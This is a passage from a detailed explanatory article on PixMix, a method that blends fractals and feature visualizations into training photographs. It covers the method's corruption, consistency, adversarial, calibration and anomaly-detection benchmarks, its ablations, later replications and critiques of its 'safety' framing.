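# PixMix: training image classifiers on fractal mixtures to improve several safety measures at once

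## The problem PixMix addressed and the five measures it used

PixMix is a method for training image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class on a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". It blends the training photographs with pictures of fractals and with feature visualizations, which are images optimized to activate particular neurons of a network. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2022) reported in *PixMix* that the resulting classifiers improved on five properties other than ordinary accuracy, which they called safety measures. The classifiers made fewer errors on damaged images, changed their predictions less between near-identical images, resisted deliberate attacks somewhat better, gave confidence estimates closer to their real accuracy, and separated images of unknown things from images of known ones more reliably. Earlier methods tended to improve some of these measures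 while worsening others, and PixMix was meant to improve them all.

### Data augmentation

A classifier trained on labeled examples easily learns incidental features of those examples. If every frog in the training set faces left, the network learns to use that direction to recognize frogs. The standard remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels, so the network learns to ignore the alterations. The mildest forms are random cropping and left-right mirroring. The baseline in the PixMix experiments is a network trained with only those two.

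Stronger forms change the picture more. Cutout masks a region of the image. CutMix replaces a region with a patch from another image, and Mixup averages two whole images pixel by pixel. Both also blend the two images' labels, which stretches the definition a little. AutoAugment searches for the combination of alterations that gives the best accuracy. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* particularly for damaged images. It makes several copies of an image, puts each through a short random chain of operations such as rotation, and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the training objective penalizes the network for giving different predictions on different versions of the same picture.

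### The datasets and the measures

The experiments mainly use three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes.

Each dataset has a corrupted counterpart, marked with a C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built these by applying 15 kinds of damage to the evaluation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Researchers are supposed to keep these corruptions out of training, because a network trained on one kind of blur tends to memorize it and improve little on other kinds.

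Corruption robustness is the error rate on those images, summarized as mean corruption error (mCE). The abbreviation covers two different scales. On the CIFAR sets it is a plain average of error rates. On ImageNet-C, researchers first divide the errors on each corruption *c*, summed over the severities *s*, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

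They then average the 15 ratios, so AlexNet scores 100%. The baseline's mCE of 50.0 on CIFAR-100 means it got half the corrupted images wrong. Its 78.2 on ImageNet means its error rate averaged 78.2% of AlexNet's across the corruptions. Neither the scores nor the gains in points can be compared between the two datasets.

For prediction consistency there are further versions of the datasets, marked with a P, in which each image becomes a short video: the picture slowly brightens, say, or slides sideways a pixel at a time. With *m* videos of *n* frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighboring frames on which the classifier *f* gives different answers:

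$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{\text{number of neighboring pairs on which } f \text{ changes its answer}}{m(n-1)}$$

For videos of random noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a network that labels a frog "truck" in every frame scores a perfect zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, changed its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was only being rescaled. Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate (mFR). The baseline's mFR in the PixMix tables is 58.0 on ImageNet but 10.7 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR figures appear to be plain flip probabilities under the same label, so the warning about scales applies here too.

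Corruptions and perturbations are blind to the classifier they are tested on. Adversarial robustness concerns changes tailored to it. The attack here is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and pulls them back whenever they stray beyond a small budget ε. The measure approximates the error rate under the worst change δ within that budget:

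$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x+\delta)\neq y\right]\right]$$

The baseline's error under this attack on CIFAR-100 is 96.8%, close to total failure.

Calibration is about confidence. A classifier attaches a probability to its answer, and it is calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence *C*, a fraction *C* is right:

$$P\left(Y=\hat{Y}\mid \text{confidence}=C\right)=C$$

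Here *Y* is the true class and *Ŷ* the predicted one. The RMS calibration error is the root-mean-square size of the departures from this condition:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the RMS error is √((0.04 + 0)/2), or about 14%. This is close to the baseline's 14.6% on clean CIFAR-100 images. In practice, predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so the authors group them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

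The last measure, anomaly detection, asks whether a system can tell that an image belongs to none of its classes. A detector gives every image an anomaly score *s*, for instance one minus the classifier's top confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly outscores a randomly chosen normal image:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\left(s(x_{\text{anomalous}})>s(x_{\text{normal}})\right)$$

Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. This is the only one of the five measures for which higher is better. The authors averaged it over seven sets of anomalies, ranging from pure noise to photographs of house numbers and unfamiliar scenes.

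### Gains in one measure, losses in another

These are the CIFAR-100 results for earlier methods, from the full tables of Hendrycks and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the calibration column is for corrupted images.

| Training method | Clean error | mCE | mFR | Error under attack | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.3 | 50.0 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
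| Cutout | 19.9 | 51.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 74.3 |
| Mixup | 21.1 | 48.0 | 9.5 | 97.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 12.0 | 97.0 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 95.6 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 21.9 | 50.3 | 11.3 | 97.0 | 13.8 | 90.3 |

Mixup cuts the calibration error from 31.2 to 13.0 but also lowers AUROC from 77.7 to 71.7. A likely reason is that training on blended labels makes a network less confident on all images. This helps on corrupted images, where networks are badly overconfident, but it can also shrink the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images that a detector relies on. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, Mixup makes calibration worse, more than doubling the error from 19.7 to 44.6.

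Cutout was designed to improve ordinary accuracy, and it does, but it worsens mCE, consistency, resistance to attack and AUROC. Its accuracy is higher than AugMix's, so someone comparing the two on accuracy alone would choose Cutout. Outlier Exposure, which trains a model to be uncertain on a large set of known anomalies, detects anomalies best among the methods in the table but does not improve corruption robustness.

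Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, has the largest trade-off between measures. In one ImageNet version, it lowered the flip rate from 58.0 to 38.5 but raised the clean error from 23.9% to 45.5% and cut AUROC from 79.7 to 69.8.

Outside research supports part of this pattern. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) compared such techniques on corrupted CIFAR-100 images across several network designs and found that Cutout, Mixup and CutMix did not substantially improve on the baseline. Before PixMix, Hendrycks and colleagues had also remarked in the AugMix paper that techniques that help robustness often harm uncertainty estimates, and vice versa.

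### The claim and its history

A change that makes at least one measure better and none worse is a Pareto improvement. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues say PixMix is the first method to bring "substantial improvements over the baseline" in every existing safety measure. They call it "near Pareto-optimal" in the abstract, and explain in the caption to their ImageNet results that this means PixMix usually comes first and occasionally second.

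That is looser than the textbook meaning, in which a method is Pareto-optimal if no rival does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A method that is alone in first place on one measure meets that definition even if its other scores are poor, so the paper's "near Pareto-optimal" is the more demanding description here.

The paper's own tables give less support to the word "first". AugMix, published two years earlier, beats the baseline in every column on CIFAR-100, including several that the table above leaves out. AugMix and AutoAugment also beat it in every column on ImageNet, although that comparison has no column for attacks. AugMix falls short of the baseline only in anomaly detection on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC is 89.2 against the baseline's 91.9. The claim to be first therefore holds if it requires gains on all three datasets together, but the paper also makes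 it for ImageNet alone, where it is wrong.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues first presented *PixMix* as a poster at a workshop on distribution shifts at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference. The abstract called it "the first method to comprehensively improve safety measures". A longer version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2021, and the computer vision conference CVPR published the paper in June 2022. By then the abstract had dropped "first", though the body kept it. The workshop version had six authors, several of them at UC Berkeley: Dan Hendrycks, Andy Zou, Mantas Mazeika, Leonard Tang, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. The CVPR paper added Bo Li as a seventh author. Steinhardt's group has since turned largely to language models. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists papers up to 2026 on topics such as translating a model's internal activations into plain language.

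The safety vocabulary came from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda published in September 2021. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defined the field as research meant to make the spread of machine learning "more beneficial", especially with regard to distant risks and rare but extreme ones. It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety (the security of the setting in which systems operate). Resistance to unusual inputs and to attackers belongs under robustness. Calibration and anomaly detection belong under monitoring, because an operator needs to know when to override a system and a detector can warn that something unforeseen is happening. Prediction consistency has no heading of its own but is closest to robustness. PixMix therefore relates to two of the agenda's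 four areas, and only for image classifiers.

### Whether "safety" is the right word

One can object that these simply measure how good a classifier is. A better network makes fewer mistakes on foggy pictures because it makes fewer mistakes on pictures in general, so calling the result safety adds nothing. The agenda supports this objection to some extent, since Hendrycks and colleagues said they would focus on cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety, or where the problems were otherwise likely to become harder.

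Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the objection empirically in *Safetywashing*. Hendrycks and Mazeika were co-authors, so they were partly auditing their own field. For image models, the team used ImageNet accuracy to measure capability and computed its rank correlation with safety scores across dozens of networks. A high correlation means that a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. The team counted any correlation below 40% as low.

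How strongly calibration correlated with accuracy depended on the formula used to measure calibration. RMS calibration error, the measure used for PixMix, had a correlation of only 15.2% with accuracy. The Brier score, a common alternative that averages the squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 98.5%. Its correlation was higher because it is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises.

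The correlation also differed between robustness measures. For PGD attacks it was −41.8%, so among the adversarially trained networks in that test, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. For ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, it was 97.9%. Ren and colleagues did not cover anomaly detection and give no figure for mCE or consistency.

The objection applies most strongly to corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed in 2019 that the gains in mCE from one generation of networks to the next were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". They proposed a second measure, Relative mCE, which counts only how much corruption raises a network's error above its clean level, again as a share of AlexNet's rise. ResNet-50, a standard network, had an mCE of 76.7% but a Relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. The PixMix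 tables give mCE but not Relative mCE.

This objection applies less to the main PixMix comparison on ImageNet, which trains the same network, a ResNet-50, in different ways, whereas the correlations compare different networks. Accuracy explains much less when the network is fixed. AutoAugment has the lowest clean error in that comparison (22.4%) and an mCE of 73.8. Stylized ImageNet, which trains on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, has the highest clean error (25.4%) but a better mCE of 70.9. Cutout's results on CIFAR-100 show the same pattern, with better accuracy and worse robustness. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but they consider it a weak safeguard because later researchers can raise the same score by using a bigger model.

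They also cite PixMix, with AugMix and one other method, as an example of differential progress, which is progress on safety properties relative to general capability. Hendrycks is an author of all three cited papers, so the citation is not independent support. The fixed-network comparison is better evidence, and it justifies treating the five measures as separate from accuracy. Whether they should be called safety measures depends more on how relevant one thinks an image classifier's reliability is to the long-term risks covered by the agenda.

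## How PixMix makes a training image, and which parts matter

### The pictures and the reason for choosing them

PixMix consists of a set of pictures, called the mixing set, and a procedure for blending them into training photographs. The mixing set has 18,930 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 14,230 of them from curated collections of fractals on DeviantArt, a website where people post digital art. A fractal shows similar detail at every scale, like a fern whose fronds each look like a small fern. These fractals are colorful images that people designed to be interesting to look at.

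The other 4,700 pictures are feature visualizations from Microscope, a catalog that OpenAI built for researchers to inspect the neurons of well-known vision networks. PixMix uses visualizations from the networks' early layers, where neurons tend to respond to edges and textures. Neither the fractals nor the visualizations belong to any class the classifier has to learn.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose fractals for their structural complexity. Random noise is complex in the sense that its pixels are unpredictable, so a full description has to list every one, but it has no organization. A fractal can come from a short formula and still have contours, curves and junctions at many scales. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that earlier augmentations had made images different or noisier but added little of this kind of structure, which people may use to recognize scenes.

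The authors mention fractal dimension, a measure of how a shape's detail grows under magnification, as a popular definition of structural complexity, but they did not compute it for any of the mixing sets they compared. Their experiments can therefore show that certain pictures help, but they give only indirect evidence that complexity is the reason.

### From photograph to training image

The procedure runs afresh each time the network sees a photograph:

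1. With probability one half, the program applies one random alteration, such as a rotation, to the photograph.
2. It draws a number of mixing rounds between 0 and *k*, each equally likely. The default *k* is 4.
3. In each round it picks a partner image. Half the time this is a newly altered copy of the original photograph, and half the time it is a picture from the mixing set. The program blends the partner into the current image by addition or multiplication, with equal chances.
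4. The finished image keeps the photograph's label.

One photograph in ten comes out unchanged, because it gets neither a first alteration nor any mixing rounds. The average is two rounds. After *n* rounds, the chance that every partner was an altered copy is 1/2ⁿ, so with *k* = 4 the share of training images that receive at least one picture from the mixing set is

$$1-\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\frac1{16}\right)\approx 0.61$$

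The other 39% contain no fractal or feature visualization at all.

The exact blending formulas are in the code. The version given here is from pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*. pytorch-ood is a library for anomaly detection, and its developers took or adapted much of this code from the PixMix repository. For a pixel of brightness *x* in the current image and *y* in the partner, both between 0 and 1, the two operations are

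$$\mathrm{add}(x,y)=\frac{a(2x-1)+b(2y-1)+1}{2}\qquad \mathrm{multiply}(x,y)=\frac{(2x)^a(2y)^b}{2}$$

Both treat medium gray as neutral: a partner pixel of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum and multiplies the product by one. The program draws the weights *a* and *b* independently, in one of two ways with equal probability:

$$a\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\beta,1),\quad b\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,\beta)$$

$$\text{or}\quad a=1+\mathrm{Beta}(1,\beta),\quad b=-\mathrm{Beta}(1,\beta)$$

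A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1. With β = 3, which the authors used for the CIFAR datasets, the average weights are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first case and 1.25 and −0.25 in the second. A larger β makes the blending gentler. With β = 4, which they used for ImageNet, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first case and 1.2 and −0.2 in the second.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6 in the photograph and 0.9 in the fractal. Addition first rescales these to 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. With weights of 0.75 for the photograph and 0.25 for the fractal, the sum is 0.35, which is 0.675 on the original scale. With weights of 1.25 and −0.25, the sum is 0.05, which is 0.525 on the original scale. Multiplication gives 1.2^0.75 × 1.8^0.25 / 2, or about 0.664, with the first pair of weights and about 0.542 with the second. Because the fractal is bright here, giving it a positive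 weight brightens the pixel and giving it a negative weight darkens it.

The negative weight does not match the paper's description. Hendrycks and colleagues call their mixtures conic combinations, which are weighted sums with no negative weights. In this code, half of all blends subtract the partner or divide by it, and increase the contrast of the current image. Where the partner is black, division usually gives a value far above 1, which the program cuts back to 1, leaving a white pixel. None of the published ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method) tests whether the negative weights help. Anyone who rebuilt PixMix from the paper's text alone would get a somewhat different method.

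### The alterations, and their overlap with the test

A comment in the pytorch-ood code lists 13 alterations in the original, including rotation, shearing, shifting, posterizing (reducing the number of brightness levels), solarizing (inverting the brighter pixels), and changes to color, contrast, brightness and sharpness. Hendrycks and colleagues had left the last four out of AugMix because they might overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and brightness and contrast are two of its 15 corruptions. The PixMix paper describes its training augmentations as non-overlapping, but the training recipes that Hendrycks and colleagues published for it use an option called "all-ops", evidently the full list.

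A method can score better on a benchmark when its training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which pastes patches of noise into training images. On ImageNet-C, which includes noise, AugMix had an error of 49.2% and Patch Gaussian 49.3%. On ten new corruptions, AugMix's error rose to 52.4% and Patch Gaussian's to 56.6%.

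Training on brightness and contrast changes seems to have only a small direct effect on PixMix's ImageNet result. Without those two corruptions, the average (mCE) is 79.8 for the baseline and 67.6 for PixMix, a gap of 12.2 points, compared with 12.4 for all 15 corruptions. Training on contrast changes might also help with fog, which reduces contrast, but this calculation would not show that.

pytorch-ood implements only five of the 13 alterations, and pytorch-ood's *Augmentations* includes a note that some are missing. The library also passes its severity setting, 3 by default, straight to the image functions. Every rotation is therefore by exactly three degrees, and solarizing inverts nearly the whole image, because the threshold is 3 on a brightness scale that runs to 255. Results from this version may differ from the published ones.

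### The pipeline without the pictures

The most informative ablation, Mix Input, removes the mixing set and blends each CIFAR-100 photograph only with altered copies of itself. A second variant, Mix Aug, blends each photograph only with images from the mixing set. The last column below gives the share of PixMix's improvement over the baseline that Mix Input achieves.

| Measure | Baseline | Altered copies only | Mixing set only | Full PixMix | Share of gain from altered copies only |
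|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mCE | 50.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 82% |
| mFR | 10.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 86% |
| Error under attack | 96.8 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 3% |
| RMS calibration error (corrupted images) | 31.2 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 68% |
| AUROC | 77.7 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 76% |

Removing the fractals and feature visualizations makes all five safety measures worse than with full PixMix, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that it "severely harms" them. But the pipeline without these images still keeps at least two thirds of the gain over the baseline on four of the five measures. Its error on clean images is also lower than full PixMix's, at 19.9% against 20.3%.

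Mix Input is similar to AugMix but scores better on every measure in the table except attacks, where AugMix's error is 95.6%. Part of the advantage may come from its longer list of alterations. The authors also trained AugMix without its usual penalty for inconsistent predictions, to keep the comparison fair in memory use.

Altered copies and dreamlike pictures largely substitute for each other, so the credit each deserves depends on which is added first. The pictures may therefore contribute more than the remainder left by the percentages. Mix Aug alone achieves 97% of the gain in mCE and beats full PixMix on calibration and AUROC. Removing the pictures from full PixMix worsens mCE by 3.6 points, while removing the altered copies worsens it by only 0.6.

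That smaller difference may not mean much. In *IPMix*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network with PixMix, using three random seeds, and got an average mCE of 31.1 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Their average is 0.6 above the original paper's figure, and that paper reports no spread for its ablation results.

The complexity argument therefore explains only part of why PixMix works on CIFAR-100. Most of the gains in corruption robustness and consistency don't require any new source of structure. The pictures matter more for calibration, where they halve the remaining error, and they account for nearly all of the small gain against attacks. The paper doesn't report an equivalent ablation on ImageNet, so the pictures' contribution could be different there.

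### Which pictures add something

The choice of pictures still matters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested other mixing sets in the full pipeline, again on CIFAR-100. Mix Input is the natural baseline for these results because it uses the pipeline with no mixing set.

| Mixing set | Clean error | mCE | Error under attack | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mix Input) | 19.9 | 34.1 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
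| Dead leaves | 21.3 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 15.8 | 81.8 |
| Noise with natural statistics | 20.7 | 36.1 | 94.4 | 15.9 | 85.8 |
| StyleGAN images | 20.4 | 37.3 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 83.7 |
| FractalDB | 20.3 | 33.9 | 98.2 | 12.0 | 82.5 |
| 300,000 photographs | 19.6 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
| Fractals alone | 20.3 | 32.3 | 95.5 | 8.7 | 88.9 |
| Feature visualizations alone | 21.5 | 30.3 | 91.5 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
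| Fractals and visualizations | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

The first three rivals are sets of artificial images that Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) used to train vision networks in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*. Dead leaves images are covered with randomly placed shapes, in this case squares. The second set is noise adjusted to match the colors and frequencies typical of photographs. The third set comes from StyleGAN, an image generator that they left untrained, with random weights, so its output is abstract texture. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) introduced FractalDB in *Pre-training without Natural Images*. It contains black-and-white fractals that a program draws from simple equations.

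Neither these four sets nor the 300,000 photographs are clearly better than using no mixing set. Three of the five raise mCE by at least two points, and all five lower AUROC. Only the curated fractals and the feature visualizations improve on Mix Input for corruptions, calibration and anomaly detection together. This is the paper's best evidence for its choice of pictures.

These results are weaker evidence that complexity is the reason. Photographs have a lot of organized structure and give the lowest clean error in the table, but they barely change mCE. FractalDB differs from the DeviantArt fractals in color and curation as well as in complexity, and any of these could explain why it does worse.

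Baradad and colleagues found that the key properties of good artificial images are diversity and naturalism, meaning that the images share certain statistical properties with real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite them as naming structural complexity and diversity instead. Baradad and colleagues' ranking of image sources was also nearly the reverse of the PixMix ranking. When they trained a network on artificial images alone and then tested its features on a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 58.7% with the StyleGAN images and 44.1% with FractalDB. When PixMix mixes these images into training photographs, the StyleGAN images give the worst mCE in the table, and FractalDB gives the best of the artificial alternatives.

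Later experiments suggest that the choice of pictures matters less than PixMix's results imply. Huang and colleagues' IPMix also blends artificial pictures into photographs, but it adds them in patches as well as across the whole image and has two further ways of mixing pixels. Its mCE on CIFAR-100 was 29.1, 29.0 and 28.8 with dead leaves, FractalDB and the PixMix set, respectively, while PixMix scored 36.2, 33.9 and 30.5 with the same sources. The right pictures may compensate for a lack of variety elsewhere in the PixMix pipeline. Huang and colleagues did not report results for attacks or anomaly detection in that comparison, and calibration varied a little, from 2.8 with their own fractals to 5.4 with FractalDB.

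*MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025) kept the PixMix procedure but replaced the mixing pictures with overlays of one to three sets of gray concentric rings, which can produce interference fringes. It used 14,230 of these images to match the number of fractals. The mCE on CIFAR-100 was 30.9, better than the 33.3 for fractals and slightly worse than the 30.3 for feature visualizations in the same comparison. A few overlapping ring patterns are organized but hard to call complex. Under adversarial attack, the ring images did worse than both original sources, with an error of 95.4% against 93.2% for fractals and 92.3% for feature visualizations.

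Their breakdown by corruption suggests another explanation for part of the results. Three corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise and glass blur) account for more than three quarters of the advantage that feature visualizations have over fractals. On Gaussian noise, for example, the error is 43.4% with fractals and 31.2% with visualizations. All three corruptions scramble an image at the scale of a few pixels, so fine texture in the visualizations may teach the network to ignore fine-grained damage. If so, the scale of the patterns matters more than their complexity, but nobody has tested this directly.

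Matsuo and colleagues also had practical reasons for replacing the mixing set. Some of the DeviantArt fractals are copyrighted, which makes their commercial use doubtful, and feature visualizations require trained networks and a lot of computation. According to OpenAI, systematically visualizing a network's neurons can take hundreds of GPU hours, though anyone can download the finished PixMix set.

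### Do the visualizations pass on knowledge from other networks?

Feature visualizations, unlike fractals, come from trained networks, so they might carry over some of what those networks learned. This would be a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's output, and the gains would then have little to do with how the images look.

To test whether the visualizations must come from a different or stronger network, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mixing in only visualizations from another ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its mCE, where lower is better, was 64.3, slightly better than the 65.8 with the full mixing set and much better than the 68.2 with fractals alone. Its AUROC was 85.1, compared with 85.7 for the full set. A different or stronger network is therefore unnecessary on ImageNet. This result does not carry over to CIFAR, where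 visualizations from networks trained on ImageNet photographs could still bring in outside information.

Another CIFAR-100 variant, called Iterative, computes visualizations during training from the network being trained, which is much slower. Its mCE was 31.4, and its error under attack was 90.6%, the lowest of any PixMix variant in the paper. Robustness therefore doesn't depend on knowledge borrowed from another network, but calibration and anomaly detection may. The calibration error was 12.7, and the anomaly detection AUROC was 86.7, barely above what the pipeline achieves with no mixing set.

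The visualizations may help against attacks because both are made by following a network's gradients. An attacker changes pixels in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and a visualization program changes them in the direction that most increases a neuron's activation. Blending in visualizations may therefore work as a very mild form of adversarial training. This explanation would fit the order of the results in the original paper, where the error under attack is 95.5% with fractals, 91.5% with visualizations from other networks and 90.6% with visualizations from the network itself. In the comparison by Matsuo and colleagues, however, the gap between fractals and visualizations is under one point.

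### Settings and combinations

PixMix's results change little across the values of its two settings, *k* and β, that the authors tried. With *k* from 2 to 4 and β from 3 to 5, mCE on CIFAR-100 stayed between 30.5 and 31.6, and clean error stayed between 19.7% and 20.3%. Only about 42% of training images receive a picture from the mixing set at *k* = 2, compared with 61% at *k* = 4, yet at β = 3 mCE is just 0.7 higher with *k* = 2.

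PixMix also combines well with CutMix. Adding CutMix to PixMix lowers the calibration error from 8.1 to 6.0 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where CutMix alone barely improves calibration, and from 7.0 to 4.4 on clean images. The classification error on clean images falls from 20.3% to 19.9%, but mCE rises from 30.5 to 30.9 and the error under attack from 92.9% to 93.1%.

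## Effects on corrupted, perturbed and attacked images

### Training the networks

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 40-4, a 40-layer network four times as wide as an ordinary ResNet, on the two CIFAR datasets for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). For ImageNet, they started with a ResNet-50 already trained on the dataset and trained it for another 90 epochs at a low learning rate, because networks may need longer to learn from heavily altered images. PixMix slows training slightly. Huang and colleagues measured 4,310 seconds per epoch with PixMix, compared with 3,764 for the baseline and 4,762 for AugMix.

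Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether the ImageNet baseline also got the extra 90 epochs. If it did not, longer training could account for some of PixMix's advantage, and the errors on clean images suggest that it does. Six dissimilar augmentation methods, including PixMix, have clean errors between 22.4% and 22.9%, while the baseline has 23.9%. Cutout improves on the baseline by 1.3 points, as much as PixMix does, although Hendrycks and colleagues had written in the AugMix paper that nobody had shown Cutout to help on datasets as large as ImageNet. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence for PixMix. Longer training probably explains little of the gain on corrupted images, because Cutout lowers mCE by only 1.3 points, compared with 12.4 for PixMix.

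PixMix clearly improves results on corrupted images, although none of the paper's tables gives results from repeated runs. Huang and colleagues reran PixMix on four kinds of network. For the Wide ResNet 40-4, their clean errors for the baseline, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix match the original paper's to the decimal on both CIFAR datasets. That would be surprising for fresh training runs, so the other three networks are better evidence. On those, PixMix lowered the CIFAR-100 mCE from 48.5–51.4 to 28.3–31.4. On ImageNet, with 180 extra epochs, they got an mCE of 65.4 for PixMix and 78.6 for the baseline, close to the original figures.

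### The main results

On CIFAR-100, PixMix lowers mCE from 50.0 to 30.5, compared with 35.4 for AugMix. Corruption raises the baseline's error by 28.7 points over its error on clean images, AugMix's by 14.8 and PixMix's by 10.2. PixMix also lowers the flip rate from 10.7 to 5.7. On CIFAR-10, it lowers mCE from 26.4 to 9.5 and the flip rate from 3.4 to 1.7, and AugMix has the same flip rate. PixMix's clean error is slightly lower than the baseline's on both datasets, but Cutout's and AutoAugment's are lower still.

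The ImageNet comparison includes three methods that Hendrycks and colleagues put in a separate table because these methods train on noise, which also appears in the test. ANT adds noise that a second network has been trained to make as harmful as possible. EDSR and Noise2Net pass each photograph through an image-processing network with randomly disturbed weights. ImageNet-C̄ contains the ten newer corruptions by Mintun and colleagues, and its column gives plain error rates. ImageNet-R is the set of artistic renditions.

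| Training method | Clean error | mCE | ImageNet-C̄ error | ImageNet-R error | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 57.9 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| CutMix | 22.9 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 61.9 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 52.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 54.4 |
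| ANT | 23.9 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 48.0 |
| Noise2Net | 22.7 | 71.6 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 51.5 |
| EDSR | 23.5 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 44.6 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 60.1 | 51.1 |

PixMix ranks first in only one column, ImageNet-C̄, where it leads by a wide margin. EDSR has a slightly lower mCE and a much lower flip rate than PixMix, but its error on ImageNet-C̄ is ten points higher, and it detects anomalies worse than the baseline does.

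### Added patterns and lost detail

PixMix helps much more with some corruptions than with others. The next table gives the ImageNet-C results for each corruption, with errors as percentages of AlexNet's. It omits CutMix because the paper's CutMix row repeats the baseline's figures for all 15 corruptions, evidently by mistake.

| Corruption | Baseline | AugMix | Stylized ImageNet | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
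| Noise (average of three kinds) | 79 | 70 | 65 | 52 |
| Defocus blur | 79 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 88 | 84 | 88 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 74 | 73 | 77 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 71 | 80 | 77 |
| Snow, frost, fog and brightness (average) | 72 | 66 | 68 | 60 |
| Contrast | 75 | 59 | 69 | 53 |
| Elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG (average) | 81 | 77 | 72 | 75 |

The three kinds of noise account for 44% of PixMix's total improvement over the baseline. The four kinds of blur account for 8%, and AugMix beats PixMix on three of them and ties with it on the fourth. Without the noise corruptions, the averages are 78.0 for the baseline, 71.4 for AugMix and 69.3 for PixMix, so PixMix's lead over AugMix shrinks from 5.2 points to 2.1.

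PixMix may help more with noise and snow than with blur because noise and snow add things to an image, and training on photographs with patterns mixed in teaches the network to ignore such additions. Blur removes detail, which nothing in the mixing set imitates.

The results on ImageNet-C̄ fit this explanation. Error falls from 86% to 48% on images overlaid with concentric waves, from 80% to 47% on those with a wave of a single frequency, and from 77% to 48% on those with cloud-like plasma noise. These three corruptions and blue noise account for almost three quarters of the total gain. On refraction, which bends the image without adding a pattern, error falls only from 48% to 44%. PixMix may therefore do exceptionally well on this benchmark partly because the corruptions resemble its training images, even though it does not train on the corruptions themselves.

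### Renditions and new photographs

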